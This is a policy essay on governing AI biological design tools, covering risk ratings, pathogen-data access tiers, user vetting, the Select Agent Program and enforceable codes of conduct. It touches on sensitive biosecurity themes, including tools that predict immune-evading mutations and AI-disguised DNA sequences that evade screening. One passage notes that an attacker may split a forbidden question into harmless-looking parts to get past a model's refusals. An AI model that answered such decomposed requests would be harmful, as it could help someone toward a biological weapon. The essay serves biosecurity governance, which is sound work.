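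RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 finalist tools "Red", the level of highest concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for a case-by-case follow-up. Several of the red tools had capabilities such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. According to Zakaria, more than 60% of the red tools were open source.

These percentages describe only a small group of state-of-the-art tools, not all 1,131. The share of red tools that are open partly reflects the scoring method. Availability counts towards the score, so an open tool is more likely to be rated red than an equally capable one that its developer keeps private.

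For the same reason, a colour in the index does not translate into an NTI level. A red tool would probably have a lower index score if its developer had kept it on a server from the start, but its NTI level would be the same. The index suits a government deciding which tools to examine now, while a developer deciding how to release a tool needs a rating that excludes availability.

*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, points out that the index does not name its finalists. There is good reason for secrecy, since a public list of the most dangerous downloadable tools would save an attacker a lot of searching, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the ratings.

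A survey of 375 biological AI tools found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of them, or about 11 tools. This figure overstates the problem, because a level 1 tool needs no safeguards and most tools are probably at the lower levels. It would be more useful to know how many of the riskiest tools have safeguards. The field is also much larger than the survey. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a database of 1,196 models.

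### Tiers for pathogen data

One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees described biological AI tools as a condensed form of their training data. If that is right, governments could restrict the data as well as the models. In February 2026 a policy article in *Science* proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels for restricting such data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, treats this proposal as the natural complement to NTI's framework. The version below comes from the companion paper by Bloomfield and colleagues. Each level keeps the controls of the level before it.

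| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | No restrictions; monitoring is optional |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs of use and limits on download volume |
| 2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or evade detection | Accredited identity, hardware keys and watermarked data |
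| 3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect humans transmissible, virulent or resistant to immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use, and work inside a secure research environment |
| 4 | What makes variants from families with human pandemic potential worse than the known natural forms | Screening in advance, with further identity and tracking measures in the secure environment |

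In a secure research environment, which Bloomfield and colleagues call a trusted research environment, scientists send their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way through a service called OpenSAFELY. For models trained on the most hazardous data, the operator would also stop users from exporting the weights.

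Evidence that data matter comes from Evo 2 and from ESM3, a protein model that did noticeably worse on virus tasks when its developers left viral proteins out. The Evo 2 experiment also shows that leaving data out offers limited protection, because anyone who can find the missing sequences can put them back. Jassi Pannu, a co-author of the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky, so some make their best guess and exclude viral data voluntarily.

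The proposed rules would cover only newly created data, so viral sequences already in public databases would stay there. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this because they expect the greatest danger to come from functional data, which link changes in a virus to changes in what it does and are costly to produce. However, they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If such models keep improving without functional data, the levels would need revision.

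Outbreaks are another difficulty. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but fast sharing may matter most in the first weeks, before anyone knows how significant the outbreak is. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how the levels would have worked in early 2020.

The two schemes could conflict over the gene-therapy model. AAV belongs to the parvovirus family, which includes a virus that causes disease in humans, so on a literal reading, new data on which AAV variants escape antibodies could fall under data level 3. Researchers would then have to work in a secure environment and perhaps keep the resulting weights there. NTI, however, would let a researcher with a good reason download the model. Regulators would have to settle such cases by specifying which viruses each data level covers.

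### Who decides the rating

Carter and Butchello say that nobody has established best practices for measuring misuse-relevant capabilities or assigning risk levels. In many of their case studies, organisations judged the danger of their own resources ad hoc and with little guidance.

Researchers can rarely test a tool's dangerous capabilities directly. Building an enhanced pathogen to check a model's prediction could violate the Biological Weapons Convention, and publishing the result could help an attacker. Researchers often test harmless substitutes instead and then have to estimate how far the results apply to dangerous agents. Regulators of general AI models have treated the computing power used for training as a rough guide to risk, but GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question whether that works for biological tools.

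Experts also disagree about what stops people from making biological weapons. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the evidence then available did not support popular concerns, and urged assessors to study the whole chain from obtaining materials to working in a laboratory. That advice still applies, but the paper's reading of the evidence is now dated, since researchers have used a genome model to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Even if both use the same rubric correctly, an assessor who thinks laboratory skill is the main obstacle will rate a design tool lower than one who is worried about a state programme with plenty of skilled staff.

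Rating tools one at a time misses what they can do together. Zakaria warns that the risk changes fundamentally when someone connects a biological tool to a general-purpose AI system that can plan and repeat experiments. A level 2 tool operated by a capable AI agent may be more useful to a novice than a level 3 tool alone. Judd (2026) notes a similar problem with data, where combining individually low-risk records can reveal ways to reconstruct a pathogen's characteristics.

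Under NTI's framework, developers rate their own tools, ideally with help from biosecurity experts, but many don't have access to such experts. Academic developers also have a reason to give their tools low ratings. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, whose author sits on promotion committees, says that these committees reward open code and open weights, and that most would not see a managed release as a meaningful contribution. Many journals also require open release. A researcher who rates a tool at level 3 therefore has to check users and may find the work harder to publish. RAND plans an online calculator to help developers assess their own tools, and stresses that the result will not be a safety certificate. A calculator may make ratings more consistent, but a developer who wants a low score can still skew the answers.

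Bloomfield and colleagues consider full self-regulation inappropriate for these risks. They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the classification rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting them, a committee would review each decision by a guaranteed deadline, and either side could take a dispute to a neutral body to settle. The rules would bind private companies as well as government grantees.

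They also want objective rules, and criticise existing US policy for requiring scientists to judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen. But their definitions of levels 1 to 4 all depend on what data are "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI model. They present the levels as a first draft and leave the board to specify virus families, data types and quantities. Until it does, two careful scientists could place the same dataset at different levels.

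Rating a tool too low is harder to correct than rating it too high, because a developer can release withheld weights later, after some delay to research, but cannot get published weights back. This favours starting with hosted access when a rating is in doubt, provided that someone pays for the server and for the staff to watch it. Carter and Butchello ask research funders to offer developers free or cheap hosting for this purpose.

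## Checking who the users are

After rating a tool, its developer has to decide which applicants may use it. Carter and Butchello list checks adapted from those that sellers of synthetic DNA run on their customers. Each risk level includes the checks of the level below and adds more, so someone who wants to download a level 4 tool has to pass every check.

| Check | How a developer might carry it out | Lowest risk level at which a download requires it |
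|---|---|---|
| Email and affiliation | Confirm an email address or phone number automatically. Look for an institutional address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation. Look up unfamiliar institutions. | 2 |
| Identity | Call the applicant by phone or video, or inspect a government-issued identity document. | 3 |
| Standing in the field | Look for publications, conference attendance, a profile on the researcher register ORCID or an employer with a relevant mission. Ask for training on misuse, if a course exists. | 3 |
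| A specific project | Read the grant papers, confirm that the institution supports or oversees the work, and contact someone else there who knows the plans. | 4 |

### What each check can show

An automated email check shows that the applicant can read mail sent to a particular address, such as one at a university. This keeps out bots and casual visitors, and many of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought it would reduce risk without burdening users much. But it does not show who is using the account, which may be stolen, and universities give addresses to many people who do no research.

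Applicants can also forge an affiliation. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man who had trained in microbiology and was linked to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. According to *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015), the supplier told Harris that he had to run an established laboratory to open an account. He faxed false details on a forged letterhead, gave his home address as the laboratory's, and was approved. The supplier's staff became suspicious only when Harris phoned to complain about slow delivery and described the experiments he was planning. They alerted health officials, but the vials still reached Harris, and police later found them, still sealed, in the glove compartment of his car.

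Checking an applicant's passport or holding a video call links the access request to a real person, but does not show what that person plans to do. The main use of an identity check is to give investigators a starting point if someone misuses the tool. This may also deter applicants who realise they could be traced, but it has little effect on those who do not mind being caught.

Publications and conference talks show that an applicant could plausibly use the tool for science, but they are also evidence of the skill an attacker would need. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five of them, and the US Justice Department found that the spores had presumably come from a federal laboratory. Someone working in such a laboratory would probably pass every test of scientific standing.

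If the developer confirms a specific project with a second person, a dishonest applicant would have to deceive or recruit that person. The developer can also compare later use with the project's stated purpose. But a scientist with a real project can pursue another one alongside it. DNA suppliers check further when an ordered sequence resembles a pathogen's, and often ask for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer.

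Even the simplest check needs someone to run it year after year, which is hard for a laboratory with few resources or high staff turnover. Some of the organisations in Carter and Butchello's case studies avoided this problem. A small foundation that shares data worked mainly with people it already knew. A US national laboratory allows only its own staff to run its detailed epidemic model. Government agencies request a scenario, and the staff run it and brief them on the results. Neither approach would work for a tool with thousands of users, so Carter and Butchello want shared platforms to check users on behalf of many developers.

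### Two know-your-customer proposals

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose that research institutions do most of the checking. Software that screens outputs can recognise a design that resembles a known pathogen, but it cannot reliably predict whether a new protein is dangerous. They therefore want to rely more on knowing the user, as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. The tiers in their "three-tier" scheme are successive safeguards that apply to every user, not levels of access.

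1. **Vouching.** A researcher applies through her own institution, which confirms her identity, her role and the purpose of the work. The tool's host decides which institutions to trust and expects more of them for riskier models. It also refuses anyone on government sanctions and terrorism lists.
2. **Output screening.** Software compares each design with known pathogens and hazardous functions. The host can freeze a suspicious result and ask about it.
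3. **Monitoring over time.** The host looks for patterns of use that do not fit the declared purpose. A person must review the case before the host suspends anyone.

Reviewers judge flagged output against the user's declared purpose. If a researcher working on an influenza vaccine generates proteins that resemble viral ones, the software flags them and a reviewer lets her continue. The same proteins would prompt a closer investigation if she had said she was analysing mitochondrial genomes.

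The main penalty is loss of access. An institution that repeatedly vouches for problem users can lose access for all its researchers, and hosts would share lists of banned users so that those users could not move to another tool. Feldman and colleagues write that institutions "implicitly accept responsibility" for their vetting, but the scheme creates no legal liability for harm beyond what existing law imposes. A university would risk its reputation and its access. Barring a whole university is drastic because it punishes thousands of people for one department's carelessness. Feldman and colleagues concede that competition may make hosts reluctant to revoke access at all.

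*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that companies providing general language models check who their users are. Most of these users have nothing to do with biology. A vaccine researcher might ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and so might an attacker who has broken a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. The model cannot tell from the question which of them is asking, and anything they write about themselves may be false.

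Under Wybitul's plan, the provider sorts the model's answers into categories and decides what proof each one requires. In the biology example, basic knowledge stays open, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. A user without the right proof gets a refusal and a message explaining which proof to supply. The provider could buy identity checks from existing services for less than $2 per user and would accept certificates that governments already issue. Wybitul does not assign liability to anyone but treats it as one of several pressures a provider would weigh when deciding how strict to be.

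The two plans collect different evidence. The biosafety certificate in Wybitul's plan shows that someone is qualified to handle pathogens, but it is weak evidence of their intentions. The host in Feldman and colleagues' plan gets a stated purpose, confirmed by an institution that is well placed to know whether it is true. But Wybitul's plan would leave most people unaffected. Wybitul estimates that even restricting every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, based on a keyword search of topics in a million conversations with Claude. The effect would be much greater for a virologist who cannot get a certificate, because most of the useful answers would be unavailable to them.

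Wybitul's plan also depends on sorting answers correctly, and Wybitul acknowledges that nobody had tested the suggested methods for this purpose. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) has since provided 542 test questions written by specialists. Marshall and colleagues think models should refuse to answer 249 of these for general users because the answers could contribute to a catastrophe. Answers to another 149 would be available to verified researchers, and answers to the remaining 144 to everyone. Developers can use the set to test which questions a model answers or refuses, but Marshall and colleagues note that there is little guidance on giving verified researchers controlled access.

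A provider could combine the two plans by using Wybitul's categories to decide when to ask for proof and accepting an institution's word as that proof. Neither plan protects a model whose weights anyone can download. Feldman and colleagues add that a hostile state could set up a front institution, and that no access control fully prevents an insider from misusing a tool slowly and carefully.

### The Select Agent Program

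Feldman and colleagues cite the US Federal Select Agent Program as a precedent for dividing the work between government and institutions. The program controls who may hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and ricin. Morse mentions an older scheme of this kind, a German law of 1900 that required scientists to have a state licence to work with dangerous pathogens. But the US program has run for more than two decades in its present form and publishes detailed figures.

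In 1996, after the Harris case, Congress ordered the government to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. A laboratory that already had a listed microbe and never shipped it did not have to register, so the government's list of laboratories was probably incomplete when the FBI asked in 2001 which ones held anthrax. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended the rules to possession and added background checks on individuals.

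An institution now has to register, pass an inspection and name everyone who needs access. Each of those people sends a form and fingerprints to the FBI, whose analysts search criminal, immigration, terrorism, military and mental health records. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) sets out the legal grounds for refusal, which include:

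- a conviction or pending indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison;
- unlawful drug use, which covers marijuana within the past year even where state law permits it;
- unlawful presence in the United States, or, for some foreigners, nationality;
- commitment to a mental institution, or a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces;
- reasonable suspicion of terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

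Approval lasts three years, and the FBI receives an alert if an approved person is arrested. For the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, employers must also assess whether a person is suitable before granting access and afterwards. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* recommends giving this job to someone outside the person's chain of command, such as a human resources professional or an occupational physician.

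The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report lists 8,902 approved people and 230 registered institutions at the end of 2024. The program turned away 18 people that year. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had convictions, three used drugs, one was under indictment and one had a disqualifying mental health ruling. No one was refused for suspected terrorism or espionage. Four people appealed, and all lost. By July 2024, the FBI had completed a total of 88,536 checks and restricted 500 people, or about one for every 177 checks.

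It is hard to tell from these numbers how much safety the program provides. The checks may deter dangerous people from applying, or they may mainly exclude people whose troubles don't make them dangerous. Theft figures are no more conclusive. Morse cites a review of 727 incident reports from 2004 to 2010 that found no thefts, and the Federal Select Agent Program received no theft reports in 2024. But because microbes multiply, an authorised worker could take a trace without leaving an obvious gap in the inventory.

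The program has clear gaps. A records search cannot identify a person with a clean past who means harm, which is why the anthrax letters led to the extra suitability checks. Many listed microbes also live in the wild, where someone with some training could isolate them without asking anyone. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports that the rules for synthetic DNA cover only whole genomes and leave out shorter sequences of concern.

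*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) tried to measure the program's cost by comparing the number of research papers per million dollars of funding before and after the laws. According to Morse, who co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules, the number fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. But it also fell from 26 to 17 for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unregulated bacterium used for comparison. After adjusting for that general decline, the cost of a paper rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. Morse points out other possible causes besides the rules, such as the rising price of laboratory animals and universities charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants.

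Other effects are harder to put a price on. About 40% of the researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules affected their collaborations. *Opportunity Cost Case Studies BSAT Regulations and DURC Policies* (Berger, 2018) lists abandoned research, lost training and institutions' loss of the ability to do the work. Registration can also take years. Of the 15 new applications the program considered in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, including two from 2019.

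The number of approved people has fallen by about a third since the end of 2012, when it was 13,171, though it is unclear how much of the decline the rules caused. Scientists who remain in the field largely accept the rules. In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the background check the most effective part of the rules. A survey of current investigators would miss anyone who had left because of the burden.

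### Why most refused applicants would be harmless

Nobody knows how many applicants to any of these schemes mean harm, but the number is probably very small. If so, most of the people refused by even good checks will be legitimate.

Suppose 50,000 people apply to use a tool and 25 of them mean harm. If the checks stop 80% of those 25 and wrongly refuse 4% of everyone else, they stop 20 dangerous applicants and admit five. They also refuse 1,999 legitimate users, or about 100 for each dangerous applicant stopped. Each later row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others.

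| Invented case | Dangerous applicants stopped | Dangerous applicants admitted | Legitimate users refused | Legitimate users refused per dangerous applicant stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 20 | 5 | 1,999 | 100 |
| Checks stop every dangerous applicant | 25 | 0 | 1,999 | 80 |
| Checks wrongly refuse 1% instead of 4% | 20 | 5 | 500 | 25 |
| 250 applicants mean harm instead of 25 | 200 | 50 | 1,990 | 10 |

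Detecting every dangerous applicant would hardly change the burden on legitimate users, while cutting wrongful refusals to 1% would remove three-quarters of it. A developer who wants to spare researchers should therefore review doubtful cases a second time. But that would not stop the five dangerous people who get in. Five may be far too many for a tool that could help start a pandemic, in which case the developer would also need better detection and monitoring after admission.

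The example also shows that a refusal is weak evidence that an applicant means harm. With the original numbers, only about 1% of the refused applicants did. If hosts shared a list of everyone they had turned away, they would shut nearly 2,000 innocent people out of every participating tool. Feldman and colleagues propose sharing only the names of users whose access a host has revoked for misuse, which is much stronger evidence. But misuse is also rare, so most monitoring alerts will concern innocent users too, and a reviewer who trusts the alerts too readily could add those users to the list.

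A simple count leaves out the people the checks deter from applying. If there are many of them, the checks do more good than the table suggests.

### The fairness objection

Wrongful refusals would fall unevenly. A good biologist at a two-year-old institute may have a free webmail address, few publications and an employer that no reviewer has heard of. Carter and Butchello report that measures of legitimacy often favour well-resourced, established institutions over newer, poorer and less conventional ones, particularly in the Global South. In the invented example, if established institutions account for nine-tenths of legitimate applicants, an overall error rate of 4% could mean that the checks refuse 2% of those applicants and 22% of the rest.

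Institutional vouching could make this worse. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a host might consider whether an institution has a biosafety committee, receives federal research money or already has a relationship with the host. An established American university can easily meet all three. Feldman and colleagues also argue that people with no institution have little reason to use tools that can design pandemic agents, since testing a design takes a laboratory. That is a reasonable answer to a hobbyist, but not to a scientist whose laboratory is at an institution the host does not recognise. Wybitul's certificates present a similar problem, because some countries do not issue them.

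Unfair checks can also undermine the purpose of a tool. One organisation in Carter and Butchello's case studies funds vaccine development and expects users from all over the world, so it would lose much of the benefit if its checks turned away scientists in poorer countries. Some researchers may not apply at all. One interviewee said scientists might withhold their details because they fear their research interests would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

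Human review can reduce the bias. A reviewer can accept a reasonable explanation where an automated check would find only a missing institutional address. Wybitul recommends manual approval for people who cannot get a certificate. But review takes staff time, attackers can invent explanations, and reviewers may have their own prejudices about which institutions sound respectable.

Hosted access also helps newcomers because it lowers the required proof by one step. It helps a scientist who wants a level 4 tool less, because even hosted use of such a tool requires proof of identity and some standing in the field.

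Sponsorship lets an institution apply on behalf of an outsider, such as a visiting scholar or an independent researcher. The institution vets the person and is responsible for overseeing them, and any misuse counts against it. This works best for people who already have contacts at a trusted institution. Feldman and colleagues also suggest treating an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. That would penalise newcomers, whom an institution may turn down only because it does not know them.

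Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each host. To be useful, an appeal would need a stated reason for the refusal, a deadline and a reviewer who did not make the first decision. The Select Agent Program, which refuses people mostly on matters of record, suggests that an appeal can correct a mistaken record but cannot help someone excluded by an unfair rule. To find unfair rules, hosts would have to compare refusal rates across countries and types of institution.

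## Making a code of conduct binding

Once a developer has checked who a user is, the user normally has to accept rules on how they may use the tool. These rules bind the user only if somebody can discover a breach and take away something the user values, such as an account, a grant or money.

| Means | Who can enforce it | Whom it fails to restrain |
|---|---|---|
| Signed terms of use | The tool's owner, by suing for breach of contract | Users who gave a false name, have no money or live where a lawsuit is impractical |
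| Limits on resharing | The owner, against the user who signed | People who obtain a leaked copy and never signed anything |
| Audit rights | The owner or an outside inspector | Users who keep a second copy that the auditor never sees |
| Loss of access | The owner or host, immediately | Users who have downloaded the tool or already have the result they wanted |
| Legal liability | Injured people, through the courts | Users whom nobody can trace, or who could never pay for the harm |
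| Insurance terms | Insurers, by charging more or refusing cover | Anyone who can operate without insurance |
| Funding conditions | Funders, by withholding grants | Companies with private money, and states' own weapons programmes |
| Publication conditions | Journals, by refusing papers | Anyone who does not need to publish |

Most of these penalties work on people who want to stay in the field. A university laboratory, for example, needs grants, publications and continued access to tools. The penalties do little to deter someone who wants a single dangerous design and doesn't care what happens afterwards. A binding code therefore mainly keeps legitimate users careful, which is still useful because careless users leak copies of the tools.

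### Terms that a user signs

Carter and Butchello match licence terms to their four risk levels. A level 1 tool can have an ordinary open-source licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Users of a level 2 tool may pass it on, but only to people who are identifiable and legitimate. Users of level 3 and 4 tools may not pass them on at all. For these riskier tools, they suggest asking for a signature instead of a click on an "I agree" button. They also suggest clauses that require users to leave any built-in safeguards in place.

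The level 2 rule makes each user responsible for vetting the next one. A professor who gives the model to a former student has to judge whether the student qualifies, and the student then has to judge anyone they pass it to. After a few handovers, the developer no longer knows who has the model. A flat ban on resharing is easier to enforce because any copy held by someone the developer didn't approve proves that someone broke the rule, though not who.

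A signature records who agreed to the terms and when, which helps in court. The developer still has to discover any breach, which is hard once the user has the model's weights. An audit clause would require the user to keep records and let the developer examine them. But few academic laboratories could afford to send auditors to another continent, and a dishonest user would show the auditors only the innocent records.

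Revoking a user's access is quicker than suing, because the owner needs no court. How much the user loses depends on whether they still need what the owner provides. GISAID, an international database of influenza and other virus genomes, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms before they can see the data. New sequences keep arriving as viruses evolve, so a scientist who lost her account would keep her old downloads, but they would soon be out of date. A user who has downloaded a finished AI model would lose only the updates. The threat of losing access is therefore much stronger for a hosted tool or a growing database than for a file that someone needs only once. Revoking access by mistake can also do serious damage, since a virologist shut out during an outbreak may have no other source for the data.

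Writing the terms costs money that small developers often lack. Carter and Butchello found no standard licences for biological AI tools, so organisations pay lawyers to draft their own. In their case studies, a foundation that collects datasets for training AI models found that no single agreement suited all its contributors. Organisations that combine tools from several developers may have to track different conditions for each.

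Journals could require authors to follow a code, but most currently require open data and tools instead. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees had negotiated with publishers over what they could withhold. Such negotiations can succeed. *Science* published a study of how AI-disguised sequences can evade DNA screening, and Microsoft, working with the biosecurity organisation IBBIS, put some of the study's data and tools under tiered access.

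### The Foresight Institute's enforcement ideas

The nanotechnology Guidelines were meant to become specific enough to support an enforceable legal framework. Version 3.7 had no penalties but included several ideas for them.

The Foresight Institute proposed cheaper insurance for nanotechnology developers who certified that they followed the Guidelines. It compared this to how society had responded to the misuse of cars, by making them safer, enforcing laws against bad drivers and requiring insurance. Motor insurers can price policies because they have records of millions of crashes, but nobody has comparable records for catastrophes caused by a new technology. Insurers also generally refuse to pay for harm that a policyholder causes on purpose, so a discount would mostly make honest companies more careful about accidents. Joy suggested making insurance compulsory, which would require a government.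 This was a stronger measure, because a developer whom every insurer turned down would have to stop.

Version 3.7 also recommended putting those who refused to follow responsible guidelines at a competitive disadvantage, with worse access to the field's intellectual property, technology and markets. Version 4 added research funding, designs, software, hardware and business partners to the list. This amounts to a boycott, which works only while the members own things outsiders need. Each member can profit by quietly selling to an outsider, and competition law may stop companies from agreeing on whom to boycott.

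The drafters also suggested random inspections. They conceded that enforcement would always be imperfect, but thought that unpredictable visits followed by swift penalties might be better than the alternatives. Suppose inspectors visit one laboratory in ten each year and notice a breach half the time. A laboratory that breaks the code then has a 5% chance of being caught in any year. If breaking the code saves it $1 million a year, the fine has to exceed $20 million to make the breach unprofitable on average, and few laboratories could pay that.

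Another drawback of very harsh rules is that officials hesitate to use them. Reynolds gives the example of US workplace safety law, which was so strict about toxic substances that regulators had controlled only ten of them.

Losing access to the technology may be a more believable threat than an enormous fine. Version 4 moved in this direction by reserving advanced forms of nanotechnology for users willing to admit outside inspectors, with protection for trade secrets, though no one had the authority to impose this condition.

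Version 4 had three self-assessment scorecards, which version 6 kept. Jacobstein took the idea from quality programmes in industry and government. Users scored each item from 0 for no compliance to 5 for high compliance. The cards for professionals and for industry had eight items each, for a maximum of 40 points, and the government card had eleven, for a maximum of 55. The professional card's items included considering environmental effects in advance, and the industry card's included building audit trails into designs.

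The Foresight Institute set no pass mark and gave every item the same weight. On the industry card, the earlier flat ban on replicators that could copy themselves in nature was worth five points, so a company could break it completely and still score 35 out of 40. The insurance discounts, outside inspections and disadvantages for companies that refused were all on the government card, so a company could give itself full marks without admitting an inspector. The institute acknowledged that the scoring was imprecise but said precision was not yet necessary, because the aim was to get people to start assessing themselves.

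Even a voluntary text was hard to get accepted. Jacobstein thought its talk of regulation had hindered acceptance, even though it carried no penalties.

The drafters became more confident in the effectiveness of informal norms. In 2004 they wrote that such norms "may be, in some instances, as effective as" law, and by 2006 that they were "at least as effective". Both versions relied on the same precedent, the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA.

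### Why the NIH guidelines worked

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that the first version of the guidelines, issued in June 1976, bound only research that NIH supported. The guidelines grew out of a conference of about 150 scientists at Asilomar, California, which recommended matching the containment of each experiment to its supposed risk. Other federal agencies then agreed to require compliance from the researchers they funded. Congress had not passed a law requiring compliance, but scientists who depended on federal grants could not easily ignore the rules.

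Johnson does not say why some companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, but they had a reason besides public spirit, because openly flouting the guidelines would have strengthened the case for a law. In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered bills that ranged from a complete moratorium to licences for researchers and laboratories. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached the floor. A later bill would have required anyone working outside the guidelines to report their work to the government, and several states and towns passed their own rules.

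Reynolds notes that standard licensing agreements also came to require compliance with the guidelines. A company that signed one had a legal duty to the licensor to follow rules that the government had left voluntary.

Reynolds gives professional culture most of the credit for making a code binding. He argues that scientists who believe in a rule will notice misconduct that officials would miss, follow the rule where the law cannot reach, and pass the attitude on to colleagues. This is plausible for people who share a laboratory, but professional culture helps less with someone who works alone and accesses a tool over the internet.

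The scientists who ran the system chose to keep its rules binding rather than rely on culture alone. In April 1981, when many of them thought the early fears exaggerated, the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group disagreed, and in February 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that relaxed the rules but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. This arrangement was still in place in the edition published in the Federal Register (1994), which had one section on compliance and another on voluntary compliance.

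Scientists also had a way to get rid of rules they thought pointless. From 1978, anyone's proposed change had to appear in the Federal Register at least 30 days before the advisory committee met. The committee debated it in public, and the NIH director made the final decision. NIH added 14 members to the committee, six of them non-biologists. In 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 altogether. Five years after the guidelines appeared, most of the field no longer had to follow them, so cooperating had become much less burdensome.

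Reynolds counts the guidelines as a success partly because the epidemics that early critics feared never happened. But he also says those dangers turned out not to be real. If so, the guidelines can't have prevented much harm. They are good evidence that scientists will accept rules they helped write and can change, but much weaker evidence that such rules prevent disasters.

The committee also did not try to address deliberate misuse. In June 1982 it voted against adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, because it thought the 1972 international convention already covered this.

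### The European nanoscience code

In February 2008 the European Commission recommended a voluntary code of conduct for nanoscience research, without making funding conditional on it. The code set out seven principles, including sustainability, precaution and accountability. The director who introduced the Commission's *A code of conduct for responsible nanosciences and nanotechnologies research* (2009) thought the code was very likely the most advanced model of nanotechnology governance in existence. The Commission asked member states to consider the principles when they set funding criteria, to report every year on what they had done, and to agree on how to measure compliance.

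Grobe, Kreinberger and Funda (2011), in *Stakeholder's Attitudes towards the European Code of Conduct for Nanosciences & Nanotechnologies*, reported a survey of 304 experts from research, business, government and civil society, carried out between August and October 2010 and followed by interviews and focus groups. About 80% agreed with the code's principles, but only about 20% said their own organisation had adopted it. About half thought their government had adopted the code, although only the Netherlands had formally done so.

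The 20% figure is probably too high. The project had picked people who planned, managed, funded or regulated research, and only about half of them had heard of the code before the survey. Respondents were often wrong about their governments, so they may also have been wrong about their employers.

Ignorance was only part of the problem. Some large research institutions said they already handled all research with precaution and saw no need for a special code for nanotechnology. Others wanted a narrower code with measurable criteria. *Responsibilisation phenomena* also found that the code's language and structure limited compliance.

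The code's broad wording put people off. Its accountability principle, for example, would hold researchers accountable for any social, environmental or health effects of their work on present and future generations, and no scientist can know what that commits them to. *Reconfiguring Responsibility* (Davies, Macnaghten and colleagues, 2009) explains that signing a code lets others call the signatory to account, and that companies were reluctant to sign broad promises for this reason. People can easily agree with a vague code but find it hard to adopt, because they cannot tell what critics or courts might later read into it. A narrower promise, such as not passing on a particular file, carries less risk for them and is easier to enforce.

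More than half of the respondents wanted penalties for non-compliance. Their suggestions included publicly naming offenders, cutting off research funds and making compliance a legal duty. Many interviewees preferred rewards, such as a quality label or help with the costs. Grobe and colleagues pointed out that strong penalties would contradict the code's voluntary character, and that the Commission would have to choose between the two.

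The code called for a review every two years, and CORDIS's *Give your opinion on the nanotech research code of conduct* gave February 2010 as the date of the first revision. The follow-up project produced the CodeMeter, a tool to help organisations apply the code. Like the Foresight scorecards, it relied on voluntary use. According to Nanowerk's *The EU code of conduct for nanosciences and nanotechnologies research* (2013), the project's final report in 2012 recommended extending the principles to all new technologies and to science as a whole. This recommendation addressed the complaint that the code singled out one field, but it moved further from the measurable rules that other respondents had asked for.

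The main difference between the European code and the NIH guidelines was the penalty for refusing to follow them. Biologists who rejected the NIH rules risked losing a grant, while nanoscientists outside the Netherlands could usually ignore the European code without penalty. Adopting the code brought them little benefit and added some paperwork.

### Binding the developers of biological AI tools

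Carter and Butchello note that many developers of biological AI tools have made voluntary commitments to address the risks. But with so little guidance on rating tools, a developer can sign in good faith and still not know whether a planned release would break the commitment. Agreed risk levels would help, because outsiders could check whether a developer was honoring a commitment to keep level 4 tools off public download sites.

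The conditions that helped NIH are only partly present here. Academic developers depend on grants, so funders could require them to manage access. But companies and laboratories in dozens of countries build these tools, and no single funder has the influence over them that NIH had over American molecular biology. For private developers, Davies and colleagues suggest relying on venture capitalists and insurers, who can demand responsible practice before they invest or provide cover. This would work only if they cared about the risk, and an investor who wants a quick return may prefer fewer checks.

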